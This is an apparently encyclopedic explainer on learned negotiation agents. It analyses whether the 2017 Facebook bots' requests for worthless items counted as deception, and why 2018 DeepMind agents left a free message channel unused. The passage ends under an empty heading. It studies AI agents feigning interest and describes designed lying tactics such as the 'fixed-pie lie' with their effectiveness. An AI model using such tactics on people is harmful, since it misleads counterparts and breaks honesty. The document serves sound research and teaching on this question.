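# Feigned interest and unused cheap talk in learned negotiation agents

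## What is a learned negotiation agent, and what counts as cheap talk?

A learned negotiation agent is a computer program that learned to bargain from examples or trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Two early experiments gave results that seem to conflict. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had agents divide a few items with a partner by chatting in English. After training to score points, the agents sometimes asked for an item that was worthless to them and later gave it up as if making a concession. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) built a similar game, added a channel for messages that did not directly affect the score, and trained each agent on its own score alone. Those agents mostly repeated a single symbol, from which a partner could learn nothing.

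The 2017 finding has since become a stock example of machine deception. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems mislead people, describes the system as having "learned to misrepresent" its preferences. Automated negotiation is older than either experiment, but most systems before language models exchanged offers in a fixed format without using language (*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, 2026). The 2017 agents learned English and bargaining together from data. Today's negotiating agents are usually large language models. For example, in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba haggle over rice, soap and tinned tuna.

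### The item-division game

Both early experiments used a game in which two agents see the same pool of items and must agree on who gets what. Each agent has its own value for each item and cannot see the other agent's values. An agent's score is the sum of its own values for the items it gets, but both agents score zero if they don't reach a deal. The pool below comes from a dialogue in Lewis and colleagues' paper. A and B are the two agents.

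| Item | Number in the pool | Value of each to A | Value of each to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Hat | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Ball | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Either agent would score 10 by taking everything. Both want the book and the hat, but the balls are worth nothing to A and six points to B. Suppose A starts with the hat and the balls (4 points) and B with the book (3 points). If they swap the balls for the book, A rises to 10 and B to 6. Economists call a situation like this mixed-motive, and both papers call it "semi-cooperative", because the agents compete over the items they both value but both gain when each gives up what it values less.

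A deal is Pareto optimal if no change to it would help one side without hurting the other. There are sixteen ways to split this pool. In twelve of them A keeps at least one ball, and these are not Pareto optimal, because giving B the ball would help B without hurting A. In the other four, B gets all the balls, and the scores of A and B are 10 and 6, 6 and 7, 4 and 9, or 0 and 10. All four are Pareto optimal, even the one that leaves A with nothing, because a deal doesn't have to be fair to be Pareto optimal.

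The game is hard because neither agent knows the other's column of the table. In the 2017 version, the values of the whole pool always add up to 10 for each agent, and every item is worth something to at least one of them. An agent that knew these rules could infer a lot about the other's values. A, for whom the balls are worthless, could be certain that B wants them and so could use them as a bargaining chip. B could not tell from the rules alone whether A wants them, because 26 sets of whole-number values for A fit what B can see, and the balls are worth nothing to A in only 11 of them.

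The two experiments differ in their items and in how a deal closes. Lewis and colleagues used five to seven items of three types, and also required that at least one item have value for both agents, so the two could not both score the maximum. Their agents closed a deal by each entering the agreed split separately, and both scored zero if the entries did not match. After ten turns, an agent could also end the negotiation without a deal, which gave both zero. Cao and colleagues used peppers, cherries and strawberries, up to five of each, and drew every value at random between 0 and 10, so the agents' interests conflicted more in some games than in others. One agent closed the deal by accepting the other's latest proposal, and both scored zero if they ran out of turns first.

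### Learning from people, from a score and from a partner

An agent can learn to play by imitation. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between paid workers who played the game in pairs, and trained a neural network to predict each next word from the items, the values and the conversation so far. To negotiate, the network writes what a person with those values would be likely to write. It picks up people's habits along with their English, and Lewis and colleagues report that the workers were generally honest. But this training doesn't account for how good a deal was, and the imitating agents compromised too readily.

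Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. The agent plays many games, varying its choices somewhat at random, and the training procedure makes choices that led to high scores more likely in future. Both experiments used a simple rule of this kind called REINFORCE. If an agent that has been averaging 6 points finishes a game with 8, the rule slightly raises the probability of the choices it made in that game; if it finishes with 3, the rule slightly lowers it. The 2017 version adjusts choices near the end of a dialogue more than early ones. The rule does not work out which sentence earned the points or take into account whether a sentence was true, so it reinforces a misleading request that tends to precede good deals just as it would an honest one. The agent learns to pursue whichever score the designer chooses. A self-interested agent learns from its own score only,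 while Cao and colleagues also trained "prosocial" agents on the sum of both agents' scores.

A negotiation agent needs a partner to train with. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Lewis and colleagues also call their method self-play, but only one copy of their imitation network learned from its scores. They froze the other because, when both copies learned, the dialogue drifted away from human language. Cao and colleagues let both agents learn at the same time, with no human examples.

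A frozen partner is a fixed part of the learner's environment. The learner is searching for what game theorists call a best response, the strategy that scores highest against that particular partner, and any trick that works on the partner will keep working. A partner that is also learning can adapt, so each agent's best response changes as the other learns. Learning to communicate is even harder under these conditions if the messages start out with no meaning, because a speaker gains nothing from an informative message until the listener reacts to it, and the listener has no reason to react until messages are informative. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, name simultaneous, independent learning as a main reason why agents struggle to use a channel of arbitrary symbols.

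### Cheap talk, binding offers and babbling

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable", as *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) puts it. Sending the message has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, it commits the speaker to nothing, and the listener has no way to check it. In the item-division game, "The hat is worth four points to me" is cheap talk, whoever says it and whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still have large effects, because a listener who believes it may act differently, and those actions change the scores.

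A binding offer differs from cheap talk because it takes effect if the partner accepts it. Cao and colleagues gave some of their agents a proposal channel, which showed the partner the exact split on offer. An agent that proposed to give away the book therefore risked losing it. Their message channel, which they call the "linguistic channel", carried strings of symbols with no fixed meaning and no link to the proposal. The English messages of the 2017 agents were mostly cheap talk. An agent could type "deal" and then enter some other split. But if the entries didn't match, both agents got nothing, so once they expected the same split, neither had a reason to enter a different one. This gave some credibility to talk about who would get what, but none to talk about what the items were worth.

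Whether cheap talk informs anyone depends on what each side expects of the other, which is usually analyzed using the concept of equilibrium. Two strategies form an equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a company, Rayco, that must assign a new employee, Sally, to either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. In the version where their interests align, both want Sally in the job that suits her ability. If she tells the truth and Rayco believes her, she gets that job, and neither has a reason to behave differently.

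The same story has another equilibrium. Suppose Rayco ignores whatever Sally says and always assigns the undemanding job, which is its better choice without information about her ability. Then Sally has no reason to make her messages depend on her ability, and if they don't, Rayco is right to ignore them. In this babbling equilibrium, the messages carry no information, the listener pays no attention, and neither side gains by changing alone. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, a high-ability Sally gets 0 instead of the 2 she would get with honest talk, and Rayco averages 1.5 instead of 2.

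Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even one like this in which the two sides want exactly the same thing. A silent channel is therefore weak evidence that the agents had reason to distrust each other. Conflict can still rule out informative talk. If Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) states that cheap talk generally works better the more closely preferences align, because conflict creates an incentive to deceive. The interests of self-interested agents in the item-division game are only partly aligned, and the formal theory addresses how much informative talk is possible in such cases.

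Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd in the friendly version of Sally's story. People who share a language start from what words usually mean and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to lie, so they don't treat "my ability is high" as noise. The 2017 agents learned such a language from their human examples, but the symbols in the 2018 message channel had no usual meaning.

An equilibrium is also only a point where play could settle, and training is not guaranteed to reach it. An agent that has learned to beat a frozen partner may be far from any equilibrium, because the partner could not improve its own play.

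### Lies, misleading demands, silence and empty channels

Talk can fail to inform a partner in several ways that are easy to confuse. Agent A, with its three worthless balls, is again the example.

A might falsely write "each ball is worth three points to me". On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), this is a lie if A believes it is false and intends B to believe it. Even this case is less clear-cut in bargaining than elsewhere. Some philosophers hold that a hardened negotiator who tells another "that is the highest I can go" is not lying, because neither of them takes such remarks as a guarantee of truth.

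Or A might ask for the balls. A request is not a statement, so on the same definition it cannot be a lie. But it can still mislead, because B will infer that A wants the balls and may then give up the book to get them. The philosopher Thomas Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and a request can do that as easily as an assertion. Both definitions depend on belief and intention, which nobody can read directly from a network trained only on a score.

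Third, A might talk about the book and the hat and never mention that it has no use for the balls. The encyclopedia's traditional definition does not count withholding information like this as lying, though silence can deceive in some circumstances. Carson treats withholding information as separate from deception. Miceli-Barone and colleagues grade the honesty of language-model negotiators along similar lines. Outright lies score 0, misleading but technically true claims score 1, and withholding information that would hurt the speaker if revealed scores 2. The two higher grades are for increasing openness.

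Their scale has no grade for a channel that carries no information, and a scale for agents that already share English hardly needs one. Cao and colleagues did find such a channel, however, and it is easily mistaken for withholding. An agent can withhold a fact only if it has some means of conveying it. If A and B never settled on a symbol for "ball" or for "worthless", A is not withholding anything when it fails to tell B that the ball is worthless.

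*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) offers two checks for whether agents are using a channel. "Positive signaling" means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. "Positive listening" means that the messages change what the other agent does. A channel that always carries the same symbol fails the signaling check, because a message that never varies cannot depend on anything. Passing the signaling check does not show that the messages affect the other agent. In simple games with a free channel, Lowe and colleagues found agents whose messages predicted their own next moves but did not change how their partners played.

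## How did a negotiation bot learn to ask for items it did not want?

Lewis and colleagues, from Facebook's AI research lab and Georgia Tech, presented their negotiation agents at a language-processing conference in Copenhagen in September 2017. The earlier systems they knew of that bargained in ordinary language translated each sentence into a formal code and then chose a move in that code. Their agents instead learned to interpret, decide and speak directly from recorded conversations. Nobody wrote a rule for bluffing or any other tactic, so the feigned interest must have come from the human examples, from optimizing for points, or from both.

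### The human dialogues

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied the conversations. They earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. Each pair divided books, hats and balls under the rules described earlier. The 5,808 dialogues cover 2,236 scenarios, each with one pool of items and a set of values for each player. Lewis and colleagues kept 252 scenarios out of the training data to test their agents on unfamiliar ones.

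The conversations averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. About 80% ended in a deal, players averaged 6.0 points, and 77% of the deals were Pareto optimal. Some pairs bargained hard. *Deal of No Deal?*, first author Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, includes an exchange in which one player made a "final offer" of four books and the other demanded an even split or nothing. They taunted each other about walking away empty-handed, then settled.

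The paper describes the workers as generally honest but reports no measurement of their honesty. Facebook's June 2017 announcement of the work describes feigned interest as a tactic people use regularly, so the training data may have contained some examples of it.

### A network that imitates both speakers

The simplest of the four systems in the paper only imitates. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running numerical summary of what it has read. Before the conversation starts, the network receives the count and value of each of the three item types. It then draws each word according to the probabilities it has learned, until it produces a marker that ends the turn.

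Each human dialogue became two training examples, one from each player's side. An example contains that player's values but not the partner's, and markers show which turns the player wrote and which the player read. The network learned to predict both players' words, so it can produce its own messages and predict a partner's replies. Another part of the network processes the finished conversation and picks the split of items to enter.

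The imitating network gave in easily. In one example from Lewis and colleagues, it answers "I'll take everything" with "Sounds good to me!" One reason, they write, is that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so an acceptance often has a higher probability than any particular counteroffer, even when a counteroffer would earn more.

The researchers also expected imitation to discourage misleading turns. Suppose players who had no use for books seldom asked for them. A network trained on those players' dialogues will give a request for books a low probability when books are worth zero. Players who do value books make the same request all the time, so to feign interest, an agent only has to use a common sentence in a situation where people rarely use it. Both of the paper's methods for pursuing points can lead an agent to do this.

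### Learning from the score

The first method is reinforcement learning against the frozen copy of the imitation network. After each dialogue, the REINFORCE rule goes back over the words the learner wrote and gives each one a weight:

R(xₜ) = γᵀ⁻ᵗ (r − μ)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, T is the length of the dialogue, r is the learner's score in this dialogue, and μ is the running average of its scores. The discount factor γ is 0.95, so words further from the end count for less. The paper's formula sums these terms over all the words the learner wrote. Training raises a word's probability in that context if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

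Suppose an agent that has been averaging 6 points opens by asking for a worthless item, gives it up later and finishes with 10. In a dialogue of 50 words, about the average length of the human dialogues, the last word gets a weight of 4 and the first a weight of about 0.3. The opening request gets much less credit than the closing concession, but that credit builds up if such openings keep preceding good deals.

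After every four updates of this kind, Lewis and colleagues made one ordinary imitation update on the human dialogues, to keep the agent's language close to people's. If the workers seldom feigned interest, the imitation updates would have made the tactic less likely, while the score could make it more likely. Training ran for 4,086 simulated conversations.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, ran the same code on the same game without the imitation updates. Their agent generally picked an offer and repeated it in the same words, such as "i need the ball." People who chatted with it rated its human-likeness 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for an agent trained only to imitate. They reached a deal with it a third of the time, compared with about two-thirds for the reinforcement-learning agent in the original paper. The two experiments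 used different groups of workers, so the missing updates may not explain the whole gap in deal rates.

### The drift from English and the shutdown story

The imitation updates, like the frozen partner, were meant to stop the drift from human language that set in when both agents learned. Lewis's slides show some of the drifted text, including a line that begins "balls have zero to me" and then repeats "to me" many times. The points depended only on the deal, so training for them did nothing to preserve good English. Freezing one agent and mixing in human dialogues largely solved the problem. On people's messages, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between, was 5.47 for the imitation network and 5.86 after reinforcement learning.

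In the summer of 2017, the press turned this drift into a story that researchers had shut down their bots in alarm because the bots had invented a secret language. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that nobody had panicked and that the project had not been shut down. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the runs in which the bots' English had decayed, and it changed the training. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, gives the same account and adds that the research continued.

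It is less clear whether the garbled text counts as a language. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, suggested at the time that repeating a word might stand for a quantity. The paper does not report testing whether the partner understood repetition that way. In any case, the agent in the paper's example of feigned interest wrote ordinary English.

### Planning by simulated endings

The second way of pursuing points does not change the network at all. The agent plans during the negotiation, using a procedure that Lewis and colleagues call dialogue rollouts. Each time it has to speak, it goes through these steps:

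1. The network generates ten candidate turns, each a complete message that the agent could send.
2. For each candidate, the network plays out the rest of the conversation five times, writing both the agent's turns and the partner's.
3. For each simulated ending, it works out the most likely split and how many points that split gives the agent. It multiplies the points by the probability it assigns to the split, because the real agents would score zero if their entries differed.
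4. It averages the results for each candidate, and the agent sends the candidate with the highest average.

A simplified example in Lewis's slides compares two candidate replies, each with two simulated endings. The partner has offered the agent one book and wants to keep everything else. If the agent accepts, it gets 2 points in both simulations. If it refuses and says it needs all three hats, the partner gives in in one simulation, for 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, for 6. Refusing averages 7.5 points, so the agent refuses, although the imitation network might have assigned a higher probability to accepting.

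A request for worthless items can be chosen in the same way. If simulated partners tend to answer a large demand by settling for a split that gives the agent everything it values, the demand gets a high average reward, even if it included items the agent had no use for. Lewis and colleagues give deception as an example of what planning makes possible, since a deceptive turn could be improbable under the imitation network and still earn a high reward.

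However, the agent can choose a misleading turn only if it is among its ten candidates. The candidates are drawn from the network's own probabilities, and a further setting made unlikely words rarer, so a word that was a tenth as probable as another became a hundredth as probable. An agent that plans with the plain imitation network may therefore rarely have a misleading turn to consider. The strongest system in the paper plans with a network already trained with reinforcement learning. If that training made misleading turns more common, planning would have had more of them to choose from. The two methods could plausibly reinforce each other in this way, but the paper does not test it.

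Planning also depends on how accurately the network simulates the partner. The network generates the partner's replies without access to the partner's values, and it was trained on conversations that mostly ended in agreement, so it will tend to predict that a stubborn demand succeeds.

### How the four systems did

Lewis and colleagues tested four systems on scenarios held back from training: imitation alone, reinforcement learning, rollouts with the imitation network, and rollouts with the network trained by reinforcement learning. Each system negotiated with the imitation network and with people on Mechanical Turk. The people were told that their partner was human, and few seemed to realize it wasn't. In the table, the system's score comes first in each pair. Scores under "All dialogues" include failures to agree as zero.

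| System | Opponent | Score, all dialogues | Score, agreed deals only | Agreed | Deals that were Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation network | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 6.2 vs. 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation network | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 7.9 vs. 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Rollouts | Imitation network | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 7.9 vs. 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Both | Imitation network | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 8.8 vs. 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
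| Imitation | People | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 6.2 vs. 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | People | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 6.4 vs. 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | People | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 7.1 vs. 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Both | People | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 8.0 vs. 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Against the imitation network, the system that used both methods did best on every measure. It scored almost twice as much as its opponent and reached a deal in 94.4% of dialogues. Against people, it still averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but 43% of the dialogues ended without one, which lowered its overall average to 4.6. The system that only imitated people averaged 4.7.

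The paper states that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform imitating agents in negotiations with people. They did score more points in agreed deals and did better relative to their partners, but only the system that used rollouts without reinforcement learning beat imitation on average points across all dialogues. The system that used both methods finished ahead of its human partners mainly because they averaged 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for people negotiating against the imitating agent.

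Lewis and colleagues attributed the failures to aggressive bargaining. People often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a partner that would not compromise, and the agents that pursued points tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. In a dialogue from Lewis's slides, the agent repeats "I will take the balls and hat" while the human asks whether it is reading the messages, and they reach no deal. Such persistence worked on the imitation network. He and colleagues observed that their own version of that network often agrees after a few turns of insistence.

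Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, found a similar pattern when they repeated the reinforcement-learning method and had each agent negotiate with about 100 people. About 20% of the standard agent's dialogues ended without a deal. When they changed the reward so that the agent lost points for any gap between the two negotiators' scores, the rate fell to about 5%.

The strongest system also picked up a habit of opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counteroffer. This annoyed its human partners and looks more like a mistake than a tactic. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the habit came from the human dialogues, where messages that began with "I agree" usually appeared near the end and partners rarely went on negotiating after them. An agent that had learned this pattern would expect the same opening to get its own offer accepted, whether or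 not it had agreed to anything.

### The worthless books

The paper's example of feigned interest comes from a conversation between a person and the system that used both methods. The pool held four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued each hat at five points and the books and ball at zero. The person valued the books at one point each, and the hats and ball at two points each.

The agent opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, so its first demand included four books that were worth nothing to it. The human refused, saying the ball would earn them no points, although it was worth two. The agent then said that it needed the hats and that the human could have the rest. The human accepted. The agent scored the maximum of 10 points, and the human scored 6.

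Lewis and colleagues interpret the agent's initial interest in the books as a feint that let it "compromise" later without giving up any points. This may or may not amount to deception. Lewis describes the models as "apparently deliberately deceptive" in a slide heading above a second dialogue, where two of the three item types appear to be worth nothing to the agent.

The paper reports "numerous cases" of this behavior but does not give a count, say what share of dialogues contained a feint, or identify which systems produced them. It also does not report how often the imitating agent or the human workers asked for worthless items and later gave them up. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much of the behavior came from the pursuit of points. Facebook's announcement says that the researchers did not program the tactic and that the bot discovered it as a way of achieving its goals.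 The first claim is well supported, since the system contained no rules for tactics. The second would need a comparison showing that agents trained or planning for points feinted more often than the agent that only imitated people.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later tried to measure deception in dialogue turn by turn in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. Using a language model as the judge, they found deceptive behavior in about 26% of turns across eight models and four kinds of conversation, even when the instructions seemed harmless.

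## Was asking for worthless items deception?

Lewis and colleagues thought so. They write that their agents "learnt to deceive" simply by trying to achieve their goals, and they describe deceit as a complex skill that children learn relatively late because it requires guessing what someone else believes. Their printed example is the conversation about the worthless books. Whether it supports such a strong description depends partly on how deception is defined and partly on facts about the agent and its partner that they do not report.

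### The words and the points

The agent first offered only the ball, then said it needed the hats and the human could have the rest. The first message is an offer, which is neither true nor false. The second contains the agent's only claim about its own interests, and that claim is true because only the hats had any value to it.

Only the human's complaint that the ball would earn them nothing conflicts with the listed values. It may have been a lie, a misreading of the screen, or a loose way of saying that two points was too little. Anyone who looked only for false statements would accuse the human of deception but not the agent.

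The table compares the agent's first demand and the final deal with the most obvious alternative, one hat each.

| Deal | Agent gets | Human gets | Agent's score | Human's score | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demand | 4 books, 2 hats | 1 ball | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Final deal | 2 hats | 4 books, 1 ball | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| One hat each | 1 hat | 4 books, 1 hat, 1 ball | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 |

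Giving up the books raised the human's score by four points and didn't lower the agent's. The agent would have lost points only if it had given up a hat.

Even so, the human did not do badly. No other split of this pool has a higher total or a higher product of the two scores. The product is a standard benchmark for a fair bargain, which John Nash proposed in 1950. The human would not have gained by swapping shares with the agent, because the two hats were worth only four points to them. Giving each side one hat would have made the scores only slightly more equal, with a gap of 3 points instead of 4.

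The human might still have done better by holding out for a hat, since five points are better for the agent than no deal. Someone who knew that the books and the ball were worthless to the agent would have had more reason to try. If the feint did harm, it was probably by hiding this chance to gain two points.

### Intending a false belief

The traditional definition of deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is close to Carson's but also requires the deceiver to know or believe that the induced belief is false. An offer can deceive, just as a statement can, but only if it causes a false belief. If the human never thought that the agent wanted the books, the agent did not deceive them. The human's reply mentions only the ball, and the paper does not report that anyone asked the human what they had inferred.

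Intent is harder to establish. The agent received its own values as numbers, so in a limited sense it had the information that the books were worthless. To intend to create a false belief, it would also need to represent what its partner would believe. The planning procedure predicted the partner's words and the final split, so it could favor demands that tended to end well without representing why they did. The network may have learned such a representation, which could have helped it predict replies, but the paper reports no search for one.

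The same difficulty arises with much more capable systems. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), whether a misleading act is strategic or a reflex depends on the deceiver's beliefs, and researchers disagree about when a language model has any. Some would attribute a belief to a model whenever that helps predict its behavior. Others also require the model to have an internal structure that reflects what it believes.

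The 2023 survey *AI Deception* defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others, as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals. The 2017 agent clearly pursued another outcome, because its training and planning both aimed at scoring points. But the definition also requires a regular pattern of false beliefs in the agent's partners, and "numerous cases" of requests for worthless items do not establish one.

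A rule of thumb in the same survey is to ask whether people would call the behavior deceptive in a human. In bargaining, the answer depends on the motive for the request, which the agent's words alone don't establish. Few people would call a buyer deceitful for opening with an ambitious demand, but many would if the buyer had pretended to care about the garden furniture in order to give it up later.

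### Beliefs further from the truth

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gives a definition that depends on the listener's beliefs. A message is deceptive if some other message that the sender could have sent would have left the listener closer to the truth. Formally, message m is deceptive if there is an alternative n for which

μ(·|m) = p μ(·|n) + (1 − p) ρ

Here μ(·|m) is the probabilities the listener assigns to the possible states after hearing m, and ρ is any set of probabilities that rules out the true state. The number p is at least 0 and less than 1, and the alternative n must give the true state a probability above 0. The beliefs that m produces are thus the beliefs that n would have produced, mixed with error.

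The human could work out from the rules of the game and their own values that the agent had one of twelve possible sets of whole-number values, six of which made the books worthless. If the twelve are treated as equally likely, the starting probability that the books were worthless to the agent is 50%. Suppose, using invented figures, that the opening demand lowered this to 30% and that opening with "I need the hats and you can have the rest" would have raised it to 90%. The equation then holds with p = 1/3, so the demand was deceptive. The agent was able to send the better message, because it did so on its next turn.

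But this definition is easy to satisfy. If the demand had left the human's belief at 50%, it would still count as deceptive, because the alternative would have led to 90%. A negotiator who keeps quiet about what an item is worth can also be deceptive. Sobel acknowledges that the definition may permit "too much" deception and therefore treats harm separately. A message is damaging if another message would have led the listener to a decision better for the listener. Even under this definition of deception, nobody can deceive a listener who ignores the messages.

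Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive message that would not have been the sender's best choice if the listener had known the truth. The demand for the books plausibly fits, because a human who knew they were worthless to the agent would have had no reason to treat the agent giving them up as a concession.

Abdulhai and colleagues also measure deception by its effect on the listener, but they compare the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation. Their "belief misalignment" score is the change in the listener's error over the conversation, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent. They had 20 people rate 60 dialogues, some from the item-division game, for deceptiveness. The score correlated with these ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements.

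On this measure, the result for the worthless books depends on when one measures the human's error. With the invented figures, the error rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after the opening demand. In the second message, the agent reveals that it cares most about the hats. If that brings the human to 60%, the error falls to 0.4, and the whole exchange has moved the human slightly closer to the truth. The second message might have brought the human closer still if it had come first, because after the demand it sounds like a sacrifice.

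A reasonable listener could be misled in this way. The human may have known that people who ask for books usually want them, but not how this partner behaved when books were worthless to it. Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* models players with this kind of coarse knowledge, who are right about an opponent's behavior only in broad terms. Applied to bargaining, the model produces a deceptive tactic that is hard to explain if everyone is fully rational.

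### Greed, imitation or luck

All these definitions assume that the demand was connected to the later concession, which may not be true. An agent trained on its own score has no particular reason to leave worthless items out of an opening demand. The extra books add nothing to its score, but asking for them doesn't lower it unless the partner walks away. An agent that asked for almost everything and backed down when it met resistance would produce the same conversation. This agent also offered the worthless ball immediately, so it was not saving every worthless item for later.

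The earlier example with one book, one hat and three balls, which comes from a conversation with the same system, counts against a fixed habit of feigning interest. Only the human valued the balls, so the agent had an ideal opportunity to feign interest in them. Instead, it opened by offering them in exchange for the book and the hat. It held out when the human refused and finished with the same scores, 10 to 6.

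Both sides gain from trade in this game by giving up items that are worthless to them, so doing this is not suspicious in itself. The instructions for language models playing the game in *IB-RL* (2026) include "concede low-value items strategically". Giving up an item is a feint only if the agent asked for it earlier so that giving it up would look like a concession.

The agent may also have copied such requests from people. He and colleagues print two chats in which a person negotiated with a bot over two books, a hat and two balls. The hat was worth nothing to the person, who asked for it both times. In one chat the person wrote "i need a hat and a book", and the bot agreed, which wasted a hat worth two points to the bot. In the other, the person asked for the hat and one book, then gave up both and ended with 4 points to the bot's 10. These requests don't look strategic, and carelessness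 or a wish for a balanced split would explain them just as well. A network that learned from similar conversations could ask for worthless items without being rewarded for it.

Chance could also have played a part. The planner compared ten candidate messages using only five simulated endings for each. If simulated scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, an average of five is typically off by about 1.3, and the top scorer among ten equally good messages will look about 2 points better than it is. The planner could have chosen a demand that included the books because of this sampling error alone.

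Counting requests for worthless items would help to separate these explanations. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021) uses a version of the game in which agents exchange coded offers, such as one book, two hats and one ball, so a program could find every request for an item worthless to the agent. Researchers could code the 2017 messages in the same way and compare the human workers, the imitation network and the agents that pursued points. If the imitation network asked for worthless items as often as the others, copying would be enough to explain the requests. If training increased requests for all items equally, the agent had probably just become greedier.

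If the agent was feigning interest, it should ask for worthless items mainly when its partner is likely to want them, and it should get better deals by asking for them and then giving them up than by never asking. Rerunning the planner with hundreds of simulated endings per candidate would show which choices were due to luck. To find out whether partners were misled, researchers would also have to ask them after each message to guess how much the agent values each item.

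### Misrepresentation by people and by design

People use this tactic deliberately. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied negotiations that included a common-value issue, one on which both sides want the same outcome. A negotiator who notices this first can pretend to want the opposite, then "give in" and ask for something in return. Participants in their laboratory simulation misrepresented this issue in 28% of negotiations, and doing so led to favorable outcomes. The tactic was more likely when negotiators were self-interested and less likely when both had realized that their interests matched.

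The worthless books come close to a common-value issue, where both sides want the same outcome. The human wanted the books, but the agent was indifferent to who got them. O'Connor and Carnevale found that some negotiators actively misstated their preference on such issues, while others kept quiet about it when the other side made a favorable offer. *Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, describes a third practice, misleading people with true statements. The agent's opening demand doesn't quite match any of these, because it implied an interest in the books without stating one.

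Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how a program could use the tactic on purpose. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Every piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. To her, an apple is worth $10 and an orange nothing. If both are honest, she can take two apples and he can take the rest, which gives them $20 each. But if she claims to like all fruit equally, three apples for her and three oranges for him looks like an even split. She gets $30 and he gets $15, so her lie costs him $5 compared with the fair deal.

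They call this the "fixed-pie lie". The liar claims to have exactly the same preferences as the other side, which is believable because people often assume from the start that their interests are opposed. The researchers calculated the lie's effect for all 14,400 ways two negotiators could rank five issues. When the liar already knew the other side's preferences, lying never did worse than honesty. When the liar had to learn those preferences by asking, and reveal something in return each time, it sometimes did worse than an honest agent.

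They then tested the lie on 75 people recruited online. Each person read an imagined dialogue with a partner. The partner's offer was the same for everyone, and only its statements about its own preferences differed.

| Partner's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 |
| None | 56% | 3.04 |

Because the offer never changed, the difference must come from what people believed about the partner. The offer looked worse when the partner was honest, because people then knew how much the partner was keeping. The participants were judging a hypothetical conversation, with no points of their own at stake, so the effect could be smaller in real bargaining. Still, the result suggests how the demand for the books could have helped the 2017 agent. A human who knew that the agent lost nothing by conceding the books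 might have thought 10 to 6 unfair and held out for a hat.

The intent behind the lying program is also much clearer. Its designers chose which false preferences it would report so that a lopsided deal would look fair, whereas nobody made such a choice in the 2017 system.

Gratch and colleagues also suggest a defense, proposing the reverse of the deal on offer. If the woman liked all fruit equally, she would be just as happy with the three oranges as with the three apples. In the 2017 conversation, the human could have offered the agent the four books and kept the hats and the ball. The agent would have gained nothing from that deal, and a refusal would have suggested that the books were worth little to it.

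## What happened when self-interested agents were given a free message channel?

The 2017 agents started out with English, so that experiment could not show whether bargaining alone would lead agents to develop a language. Kris Cao and five DeepMind researchers investigated this in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, using agents that had no human dialogues to imitate. Self-interested agents learned to bargain when they could see each other's offers, but when they could exchange only free messages, they did no better than agents that could not communicate.

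### An unpredictable deadline

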